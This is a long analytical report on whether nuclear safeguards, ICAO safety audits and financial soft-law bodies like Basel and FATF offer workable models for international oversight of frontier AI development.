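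Iraq had also planned to seize its safeguarded uranium straight after a routine inspection and make a single bomb. The IAEA decided how often to visit based on the amount of material in each reactor. Neither reactor held a significant quantity, but together they did. Fischer calculates that counting the two reactors' uranium together would have meant at least four visits a year, which would have halved the time Iraq had before the next inspection.

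Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, told its Board that the agency could find hidden programmes if it had intelligence from governments, a right to visit suspect sites at short notice, and the Security Council's backing. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. States choose whether to accept it, and 140 have done so, according to Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security specialist writing in Asterisk.

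### North Korea

In North Korea, inspectors found a problem that governments could not solve. Measurements in 1992 suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite images of suspect sites, and in 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council.

Fischer describes the Council as more hesitant than it had been over Iraq, which had just lost a war. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The affair is good evidence that using both accounts and intelligence helps detect violations, but also that detection may not be enough.

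### Iran

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iranian dissidents, not routine inspections, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors followed up the claims, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. Because Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, it was able to stop in 2021.

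The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) stated that Iran still had no credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material at three sites. On 12 June the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The German broadcaster DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding and 11 countries abstained. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in.

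Inspectors had been due that day at a new enrichment plant in Isfahan. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency has also been unable to verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Director General Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for ten bombs. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had visited only one Iranian facility since the strikes, the Bushehr power plant.

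Pressure from the Board has not restored access. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections after the Board passed a critical resolution in November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, the Board resolved by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), also shows that a year after finding Iran in violation, the Board had still not decided when to make its required report to the Security Council.

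Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Iran answered in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

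The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, but the IAEA also lost track of the uranium. Striking data centres, which some advocate as a last resort, would probably make inspectors lose track of chips in the same way, since a government under attack has a strong reason to hide its remaining chips and keep inspectors away.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

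Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against an "IAEA for AI" in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel that works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. They see no equivalent input in AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies may learn to make the best ones, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) also rejects the comparison because the technologies are so different.

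Robichaud defends a modest version of the analogy. He thinks computing power is probably AI's bottleneck, and that large clusters of chips can be found and watched. Nuclear materials were also harder to control than the critics suggest. After 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada tried to buy up all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. They largely succeeded for some years, until South Africa sold a large amount to France in 1963 without safeguards. Fischer estimated that by 1997, 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple bomb, and that most held back for political reasons.

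The IAEA's significant quantities date from a UN study in the 1960s. They are probably too high now, but the physics of a bomb has not changed. A limit on AI training, by contrast, would have to be lowered regularly as algorithms improve.

A bigger problem is that software can be copied. By February 1994 inspectors had removed all of Iraq's known weapons-usable uranium from the country. Inspectors could not be as confident that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Even Iran's missing uranium is a physical stockpile that someone could still find and remove.

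Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because the IAEA reaches companies through governments, which sign the agreements, keep national accounts of nuclear material and admit the inspectors. AI companies would surely lobby for limits on access, much as governments with nuclear industries did in 1970.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the atomic bombings made the danger of nuclear weapons clear before states founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. Robichaud concedes that there is no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe, but answers that rules can start weak and become stronger after warnings, as nuclear rules did after India's 1974 test and the discoveries in Iraq. Strengthening the nuclear rules took three decades, which is a long time in a field moving as fast as AI. Wasil's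 answer is that an AI agreement need last only long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely.

Defenders also point to norms. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, draws lessons from how the NPT helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, yet only nine have nuclear weapons today. But Robichaud credits security guarantees, sanctions and the threat of force as well as norms and inspections, so it is hard to say how much the IAEA contributed.

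Countries without a nuclear industry originally accepted safeguards inspections in return for reactors and fuel, an inducement with no obvious counterpart in AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe AI applications in a similar way. Like OpenAI's offer of access to models, this would give the United States or China little reason to accept inspection, and it could also spread dangerous capabilities. Robichaud notes that Atoms for Peace helped to spread the technology for making bomb fuel, and the uranium that Iraq planned to seize came from France and the Soviet Union.

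The biggest weakness in the analogy is that the IAEA has mostly inspected countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have opened only selected plants, starting with the four American reactors in 1962. The Soviet Union accepted regular inspections in 1985 and China in 1989. The proposals of 1946 and 1947 would have covered the leading powers, and both failed. An agency for frontier AI could not leave out the United States and China in the same way. The nuclear record is strong evidence that leading powers can persuade others to accept inspection, but much weaker evidence that they would accept it themselves. Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from standards bodies such as ICAO, whose rules apply to leading and lagging countries alike.

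## How did aviation get safety audits of states?

International aviation bodies have twice started work before a new treaty required it. A provisional organisation operated from 1945 to 1947 while governments ratified the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that still governs civil aviation. Half a century later, its permanent successor, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), began auditing its members' safety regulators without needing a new treaty.

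### The provisional organisation

Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 and finished two important texts on 7 December. The Convention contained the permanent rules and needed 26 ratifications. ICAO explains that the delegates expected ratification to take time, so they also drew up an interim agreement creating a Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization. This agreement also needed acceptance by 26 states, but a government could accept it just by notifying the United States. The interim agreement took effect after six months, and the Convention after almost 28.

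The founders kept the provisional body weak. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, reproduced by Lawphil, describes an organisation "of a technical and advisory nature" with a maximum life of three years. Members could leave on six months' notice. But the agreement was still a treaty, and its members undertook to apply the organisation's technical recommendations as rapidly as possible. They had joined a second, lighter treaty instead of applying the Chicago Convention provisionally, the way GATT's members applied theirs.

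When the provisional Assembly met in Montreal in May 1946, the organisation had 44 members, but only eight signatories had ratified the Convention, according to ICAO. Ratification was slow partly because Britain, New Zealand and several other countries still belonged to an older aviation treaty, and the Assembly asked everyone to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947. The 26th ratification arrived by 5 March.

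By then the organisation had done a lot of practical work. Its experts had revised draft standards on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. A regional meeting in Dublin found a serious lack of weather reports over the North Atlantic, and in September 1946 governments agreed to keep ships at thirteen points across the ocean, according to ICAO. That October, representatives of 60 countries watched demonstrations of American navigation equipment in Indianapolis. A month later the organisation's radio division recommended the American landing and navigation systems as world standards, according to *The CAA, PICAO, and the Establishment of International Aviation Standards*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

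The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) reported widespread evidence that member states were already applying the draft standards as far as they could. But hardly any had sent the airline statistics the interim agreement required, which the delegation blamed on the disruption of the war.

The organisation also failed to settle commercial rights, such as which foreign routes an airline could fly. The Chicago conference had not agreed on these and left them for the provisional organisation to study. A committee spent nine months on a draft. Then Britain and the United States announced their own deal, and the Americans refused to give any international body mandatory powers in this area. The Assembly sent the question back for another year of study. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an early AI institution would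 produce the treaty. The provisional organisation did well with standards that governments had largely drafted in Chicago, but it could not get them to agree on commercial rights, which had already divided them there.

ICAO replaced the provisional organisation on 4 April 1947. It inherited the organisation's records, property, Montreal headquarters, president, secretary general and draft standards, and later took over responsibility for the weather ships. The provisional organisation's weather experts had drafted their standards in 1945 and 1946, and ICAO's Council adopted the first weather standards in April 1948. Adoption gave the standards more legal force, because states now had to implement them or notify ICAO of any differences.

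All this happened without the Soviet Union. The founders had kept a Council seat open for it, but in 1946 the Assembly gave the seat to Ireland, and the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. Its absence did little to stop other countries from making their own flights safer.

### How audits became compulsory

Under the Chicago Convention, the country that registers an aircraft certifies it and licenses its crew. Other countries must recognise those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A later ICAO Assembly resolution, *A38-5*, describes this system as one of "mutual trust and recognition". A passenger on a foreign airline therefore depends on a regulator in another country. The Convention required ICAO's Council to report violations, but ICAO had no regular way of finding them.

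The United States was the first country to assess other countries' aviation authorities. In August 1992, after a trial period, the FAA formally began rating the authorities of countries whose airlines flew to the United States, and from 1994 it published the results, according to FAA (2016). The programme was based only on American policy. Article 6 of the Convention lets a country refuse entry to any scheduled foreign airline, so the United States already had the power it needed.

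ICAO's Assembly noted in the same year that some members might be struggling to oversee their airlines. In June 1995 the Council approved a voluntary assessment programme, which began work in March 1996. It covered personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. Only the assessed country received the full report.

ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* records that 67 assessments within two years confirmed that safety oversight was a worldwide problem. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits. The Assembly agreed by consensus in autumn 1998, and the new programme began on 1 January 1999.

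The audit budget was $5 million for three years and 185 countries, or about $27,000 per country. Kotaite, then president of ICAO's Council, told *Flight International* that nobody had questioned it (Warwick 1998). The audits cost so little because ICAO was checking one regulator in each country instead of thousands of aircraft.

The voluntary stage probably made the compulsory one easier to accept, because it showed that the problem was real and let governments see what an assessment involved. The American ratings may also have helped, since a government that the United States was going to judge anyway had some reason to want a common audit by an organisation in which it had a vote.

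Although the audits are compulsory, each state still consents to them by signing a memorandum with ICAO. The Council wrote a single text for all states and allowed no changes to it, which avoided the hard bargaining over access that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The audits needed no new treaty because they checked whether states were meeting safety duties they had already accepted, under a treaty that by 1999 had been in force for almost 52 years.

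### An audit step by step

The current procedure, which ICAO describes on its website, goes roughly as follows:

1. Questionnaire. The government describes its aviation industry and compares its own rules with ICAO's standards. ICAO uses the answers to decide how many auditors to send and for how long.
2. Visit. The auditors work through a standard list of questions in eight areas: legislation, the aviation authority itself, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports. The government has to produce evidence for each answer. If the evidence is missing or insufficient, auditors mark the answer "not satisfactory", as ICAO's *USOAP Update* explains.
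3. Findings. ICAO reports the shortcomings and recommends how to correct them.
4. Corrective plan. The government must draw up a plan that deals with every unsatisfactory answer, and carry it out. ICAO checks progress from documents where it can and otherwise sends a follow-up mission.
5. Score. ICAO calculates the share of applicable questions that the country answered satisfactorily, and publishes the results.
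6. Notice of a significant safety concern. ICAO issues one if a government lets, for example, an airline keep flying below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. All member states receive the details.

The score is a simple percentage:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 600 satisfactory answers to 750 applicable questions would score 80%. Every question has the same weight, so the missing 20% could reflect mostly paperwork problems or inspectors who rarely visit the airlines. The separate notice is useful because a country with a respectable score can still have one dangerous failing.

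ICAO can also demand information between visits. A government that does not reply adequately and on time risks a new finding or even a significant safety concern.

ICAO made the results public gradually. In 1999 it began to give all members a summary of each audit. A reform in 2004 gave them the full reports, and in 2006 the heads of the aviation authorities agreed to put results on ICAO's public website. In 2007 ICAO added the notices of significant safety concerns, which only governments could see at first. Few states would have volunteered for audits in 1996 if they had expected so much to be made public.

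By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audits or related work in 187 countries, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. It still depends on governments to put forward auditors and on voluntary contributions, according to ICAO's paper for its 42nd Assembly.

### Who imposes the penalties

ICAO does not audit airlines or manufacturers, and it cannot ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to governments:

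| Who checks | What they check | Legal basis | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National aviation authority | Its own airlines, aircraft and crews | National law | Suspends or withdraws a certificate |
| ICAO | National authorities | The Convention, an Assembly resolution and a memorandum with each state | Publishes findings and warns other states |
| US FAA | Foreign authorities | US policy | Blocks new services to the United States |
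| European Union | Foreign authorities and airlines | EU law | Bans airlines from EU airspace |

Publication was the strongest sanction ICAO had in 1998, and Kotaite did not want a stronger one. "Boycotting a country will not make its airspace safe," he told Warwick. He thought that governments with poor oversight usually lacked information, money or legislation, and that ICAO should combine pressure with technical help.

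The American penalty is moderate. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. After an FAA assessment in October 2018, Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996. Its airlines could continue their existing American services but not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The country was back in Category 1 by April 2025, when the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and the shared authority of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

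The EU goes further and can ban all of a country's airlines. Its list, first published in 2006, contained 154 banned airlines after an update in June 2026. Of these, 126 were banned because the authorities in 16 countries did not oversee them adequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*. The rest were banned for their own failings.

Recovery can take almost 20 years, as it did for Kyrgyzstan. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines from 15 October 2006, according to the aviation website Gate Checked, and they could not fly to, from or over the EU until June 2026. The Commission credited the country with strengthening its oversight over that period. The Kyrgyz regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines in the last stage, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria*.

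The ban was very slow to make Kyrgyzstan reform, but from the first day it kept airlines that the EU considered unsafe out of European airspace, whatever the Kyrgyz government did. A ban can therefore be worth having even if it takes decades to change the other country's behaviour.

### What could carry over to AI

Aviation's division of labour would suit AI. A national regulator would license developers or models, an international body would audit the regulator, and other countries would restrict access to their markets if the regulator failed the audit. Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme for civilian AI that follows this pattern. This arrangement would let the United States and China accept audits without opening their data centres to each other's inspectors. Altman has also cited aviation rules as a model.

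An AI body could also introduce audits in the same order as ICAO. It could start with confidential reviews of countries that volunteer, use the results to show where oversight is weak, and then ask all members to accept the same review. ICAO went from its first voluntary assessment to its first compulsory audit in less than three years.

ICAO's auditors check a working regulator against standards that governments have already agreed on, so an AI body would first need agreed standards and national authorities able to license or refuse a model. It would also have to revise its audit questions faster than ICAO does. In 2026 ICAO was telling countries due for an audit after 1 August to prepare for the 2024 edition of its questions on airports. A two-year-old list would be badly out of date for frontier AI.

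Governments also have more reason to cooperate on aviation safety than on AI. No government gains a strategic advantage from a plane crash, and the victims often include its own citizens. If Kotaite was right that poor oversight mostly comes from lack of money or knowledge, help and publicity are sensible remedies. But a government that goes easy on an AI developer may be doing so deliberately, to stay ahead of a rival, in which case technical assistance would not change its mind.

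Aviation accidents expose bad oversight. A crash leaves wreckage, and the Convention requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry if anyone has died or been seriously hurt. The country that registered the aircraft may send observers and receives the findings. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, might show no obvious sign of failure until much later, and the developer could be the only one with the evidence.

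Countries also need each other's airspace, because an airline that flies abroad has to cross or land in territory another government controls. An AI developer with a large home market needs foreign governments' permission much less. The penalties described above also fell on countries that needed the American or European market far more than those markets needed them. The same pressure is therefore unlikely to work as well on the United States or China.

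Perhaps the most important difference is that a ban would protect Europe less from a dangerous AI model than from an unsafe aircraft. An unsafe aircraft that stays out of European airspace is very unlikely to hurt anyone in Europe. But someone could use a dangerous AI model from outside Europe to attack European computer networks, even if no European company was allowed to buy it. Restricting market access would still put pressure on the developer.

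The Convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft. ICAO's auditors arrange their visits with the government in advance and rely on the evidence it shows them. These limits are reasonable for a system meant to improve ordinary airlines. An AI body with the same limits could judge whether a regulator was competent, but it would have little chance of finding a secret military training run.

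## How do financial bodies enforce rules without a treaty?

The Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) operate without a treaty, unlike ICAO, whose auditors check duties that governments accepted in one. The three financial bodies cannot fine a bank or order a government to act. They agree on standards, governments write these into national law, and national regulators and private banks impose the consequences of breaking them. Lawyers call such standards soft law because they do not legally bind states.

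### The Basel Committee

In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, explains in its *History* that the failures exposed poor supervision of banks' international business. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up a committee of supervisors in Basel. The committee first met in February 1975 and that year issued a "Concordat", which divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between supervisors at home and abroad. Neither the committee nor the Concordat needed ratification by any parliament.

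Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members instead promise to apply its standards at home by agreed dates and to undergo reviews. The promise carries weight because the people who make it supervise banks. The charter expects members to send officials senior enough to commit their institutions, such as heads of banking supervision. Decisions need consensus, so any member can hold out against a standard it dislikes.

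A capital standard reaches a bank in roughly five steps:

1. The committee publishes a draft and normally allows 90 days for comments.
2. Members agree on the text. Their governors and heads of supervision endorse major decisions.
3. Each member turns the standard into domestic rules through its own rule-making process.
4. National supervisors apply those rules to their banks, using their powers under national law.
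5. The committee publishes each member's progress, and reviews whether the domestic rules match the standard.

The first big standard, the 1988 Capital Accord, required that

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier assets count for more when calculating how much capital a bank needs. Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion to companies, weighted at 100%, and holds $100 billion of government bonds, weighted at zero. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion, so it needs 8% of that, or $8 billion, in capital.

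A government that demanded more capital than its neighbours would have put its banks at a disadvantage. The Basel accord reduced that problem by setting a common minimum. Banks had until the end of 1992 to meet it, and in September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that Group of Ten banks with substantial international business were doing so. Virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually introduced the accord, including many with no seat on the committee.

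The Basel Committee began reviewing its members' rules much later, in 2012. By 2016 it had examined how every member applied its risk-based capital rules. According to the committee's own history, many members brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews. This is decent evidence that peer review can correct differences between members' written rules and a standard, at least among regulators who have already agreed to that standard.

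### Delays to Basel III

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the committee wrote stricter standards, called Basel III. It published the final parts between 2017 and 2019, and members were supposed to apply them from 1 January 2023.

The Basel Committee reported that only 47% of member jurisdictions had finished adopting the new rules by 30 September 2026. About 85% had the rules on credit risk, which is the risk that borrowers won't repay, but only a little over 40% had those on market risk, which covers losses on assets that banks trade. Trading desks compete across borders, so each government probably had a reason to wait for the others. The committee left Russia out of the count because Russia had not updated its progress since September 2021.

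The United States did not propose its current version until 19 March 2026, more than three years after the deadline. The consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes a revised approach with adjustments specific to the United States. It also notes a widespread view that earlier American rules had gone further than the final Basel standards. Some of the changes may therefore remove extra American requirements without going below the agreed minimum. The committee is scheduled to review the new American risk-weight rules in the second quarter of 2029.

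The committee can do little to a member that misses a deadline beyond marking it as late on a colour-coded public dashboard. Even so, nearly all members have announced that their banks must apply the standards by April 2027. A powerful member can ignore the deadline and change parts of the standard, but most of it still takes effect, about ten years after the committee finished the main text. That delay may be tolerable for bank capital rules, but it would be far too long for a limit on AI training.

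### The Financial Stability Board

According to BIS, the Asian crisis of 1997–98 led to the creation of the Financial Stability Forum to coordinate work on financial stability. In 2009, after a much larger crisis, the G20 replaced it with the Financial Stability Board. The Board coordinates national authorities and specialised standard-setters such as the Basel Committee, which is one of its members, and presses for the adoption of agreed reforms. It leaves most of the detailed rules to those bodies and all penalties to governments.

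The Basel Committee and the Board both show that states can set up an institution without a treaty. Both were created after a crisis, so they are much weaker evidence that states will set up an institution before one.

### How FATF puts a country on a list

The G7 created FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its first members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. FATF now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership was suspended in February 2023. FATF's standards reach more than 200 jurisdictions through nine regional bodies.

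The process goes as follows:

1. Recommendations. FATF has 40, on subjects such as supervising banks and finding out who really owns a company. Governments put them into national law.
2. Mutual evaluation. Experts from other countries visit and award two sets of ratings. One set rates the country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations. The other rates how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes.
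3. Time to correct. The country receives a list of priority actions. In the current round of evaluations, the United States has three years to complete its list, under the more intensive of FATF's two follow-up tracks.
4. Grey list. FATF publicly names a country with serious deficiencies and monitors it more closely. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a listed country has committed itself to fixing them within agreed timeframes.
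5. Black list. FATF names countries that have not done enough and asks other governments to act against them.
6. Removal. Once a grey-listed country has substantially completed its action plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms work and will last. FATF's members then decide at a plenary meeting.

In October 2026 the black list contained just three countries, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

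The grey list is longer and formally much milder. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places in June, including Angola and Yemen. FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to them, but regulators pass on the warning anyway. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to include the grey list in their risk assessments. The US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, tells American banks to consider FATF's position when they review their policies.

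A small country's banks usually send and receive foreign payments through accounts at larger banks abroad, known as correspondent banks. If FATF puts the country on its grey list, the correspondent bank has to spend more on checks and worries more about its own regulator. It may decide that the business is no longer worth the expense and risk. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement", and it explains how FATF can have an effect without legal power over the country or the bank.

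### Monaco's listing and removal

FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). The European Commission later added Monaco and nine others, including Kenya, Lebanon and Venezuela, to the EU's own list of high-risk countries (The Brussels Times, *Money laundering*). Monaco said it was determined to do what FATF required.

Monaco's action plan included the use of criminal sanctions in money laundering cases. By June 2026, FATF had preliminarily approved the reforms but still had to assess them on site (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). Such a visit is meant to confirm that the reforms are effective and sustainable (Rosemont, 2026). FATF took Monaco off the grey list on 30 October 2026, after 28 months.

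Monaco was easy to pressure in this way because it is small, rich and dependent on foreign money, and its government wanted to get off the grey list. Other governments have also made the necessary changes, and FATF removed at least ten countries from the list between October 2025 and October 2026, including Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The pressure has not worked as quickly on Vietnam, which FATF put on notice over slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

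### Does listing cost a country money?

The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, a period in which FATF grey-listed 78 countries at least once. In simplified form, their model is

capital inflow = α × listed + other influences + country effect + error

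where "listed" marks the period around a grey-listing and α is the effect they wanted to measure. The difficulty lies in the other influences. Investors might leave a country because of a recession, a change in American interest rates or the same weak institutions that led FATF to list it. There are dozens of candidates, and a researcher who picks them by hand can easily pick the wrong ones. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method called lasso, which keeps the variables that help to predict the data and drops the rest.

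One study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, that would be $1.9 billion less in a quarter. A small rise in unexplained money flows suggested that some of the capital had moved to informal channels, but not enough to account for the fall. In a separate analysis of the quarters around a listing, inflows recovered after the initial shock.

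The exact figure warrants caution. Kida and Paetzold estimated separate falls of 3.0% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows, which add up to more than the total. They also reviewed five earlier studies (by Kudrle; Farias and de Almeida; Balakina and colleagues; Collin and colleagues; and Morse), several of which found little or no effect.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, April 2026), a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect, with inflows falling by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million a quarter in the example above. The study used machine learning and compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions. Banks often adjust during the long evaluation, so a sudden change at publication is more likely to come from the listing itself.

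| Study | Data | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–07 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2000–06 | Direct investment down 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–15 | No consistent effect on bank inflows |
| Collin and colleagues | International payment messages, 2004–14 | Payments received down 7–10% |
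| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–15 | Bank inflows down 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–17 | Capital inflows down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital flows, bank transactions and currency trading | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The last two results conflict less than they appear to. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate what formal listing adds after banks have begun to adjust, so their estimate leaves out part of the total cost. But their method deals better with other events that coincide with a listing. Grey-listing probably reduces inflows to emerging economies by enough for their governments to notice, and the lower range is the safer one to use.

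Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect mainly in emerging and developing economies, and in those more open to trade and foreign capital. They also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after removal from the list, probably because banks find it easier to end a relationship than to rebuild one. A penalty that outlasts the offence gives governments a strong reason to avoid the list, but it also means that those already on it have less to gain from reform.

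### Objections

FATF's critics object that a few countries write rules for everyone else. None of the 22 places on the June 2026 grey list was a FATF member in its own right. Members can be listed too, and South Africa stayed on the list until October 2025, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs. The regional bodies give other countries some part in the process, and the Basel Committee has consulted outsiders since the 1990s, when supervisors from 140 countries endorsed one of its reports. But countries outside the Committee can only comment on a draft and cannot block it as a member can.

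Governments may also pass the right laws and change little else. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while imposing real costs on them. FATF tries to detect superficial compliance through its second set of ratings, on effectiveness, and through the visit before removal. The effectiveness ratings have more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. These checks are sensible, but assessors still judge the system that a government shows them. FATF can evidently change laws and affect capital flows, but the capital-flow studies leave open whether it reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their results concern financial pressure and do not show that listing reduces crime.

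The harm to poor countries and charities is a harder objection to answer. A bank that wants to lower its risk can drop every customer in a listed country, including aid groups and families who depend on money from relatives abroad. De Koker and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, associate grey-listing with lower development aid and less lending by international institutions. FATF has told governments that restrictions on Myanmar should not affect humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or personal remittances, according to Hello Banker (2025). But FATF relies on private firms to enforce its rules, so it has limited control over which customers they drop, and a bank loses little by turning away a small charity.

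### The American exception

FATF's latest evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, was good overall. Pycraft (2026) reports in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a critical commentary, that the country reached a high or substantial level on nine of the 11 outcomes and complied fully or largely with 30 of the 40 recommendations. It received the lowest rating on the other two outcomes, which were the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar professions, and transparency about who owns companies. FATF had also given it the lowest rating on ownership transparency in 2016.

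In between, the U.S. Congress had passed a law to close the ownership gap, overriding President Trump's veto in 2021. Companies began reporting their owners in January 2024. The Treasury suspended the requirement for American companies in March 2025 and removed it permanently in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original rule would have covered 32 million companies. FATF's evaluation estimates that 11,667 foreign companies a year are still covered. FinCEN also plans to delete information it has already collected about Americans.

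FATF asked the United States to reverse the exemption and put it under enhanced follow-up, but did not grey-list it. The country's nine good outcomes gave FATF a defensible reason for that decision. Still, the American government did the opposite of what FATF wanted on a weakness that FATF had first given its lowest rating ten years earlier, and the Treasury presented the evaluation as recognition of an effective system. FinCEN, which issued the exemption in August, told American banks in October to consider FATF's lists when dealing with other countries.

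A grey-listing might not have changed American policy anyway. Correspondent banks can leave Monaco or Kenya, but very few could stop dealing in dollars. FATF has a similar problem with other major powers. It suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia is on neither its grey list nor its black list.

### The conditions AI would need

FATF's lists matter because most countries need access to a few financial centres. Advanced AI also depends on a few suppliers, but the United States and its partners control most of them. A list of countries with poor AI oversight would therefore be as weak against the United States as FATF's lists are.

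The lists also depend on private firms acting on them. Banks do so because they already have to know their customers and face penalties at home if they don't. Cloud companies and chip sellers are the closest equivalents in AI, and they could refuse to serve a listed country. Without a legal duty to check what customers train, they would lose revenue by refusing and gain little. Several of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models or own shares in firms that do, so they have a stake in how strict the standards are, while a correspondent bank seldom has a similar stake in the country it drops.

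Bank supervisors could already inspect banks' accounts and restrict their business when the Basel Committee first met, so the committee only had to bring the supervisors' rules closer together. Many governments would first have to create AI regulators with such powers. An informal AI body would also need something as easy to check as a capital ratio. The 1988 accord relied on accounts that banks already kept, whereas tests of dangerous AI capabilities are still unreliable.

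Partial compliance is useful in finance. Every bank that holds more capital is a little safer, and every country that tightens its checks leaves criminals one fewer place to hide money. Common AI standards would bring similar gradual benefits, but a halt to frontier training would fail if it had an exception like the American one on company ownership.

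## Can an inspectorate run while its treaty waits?

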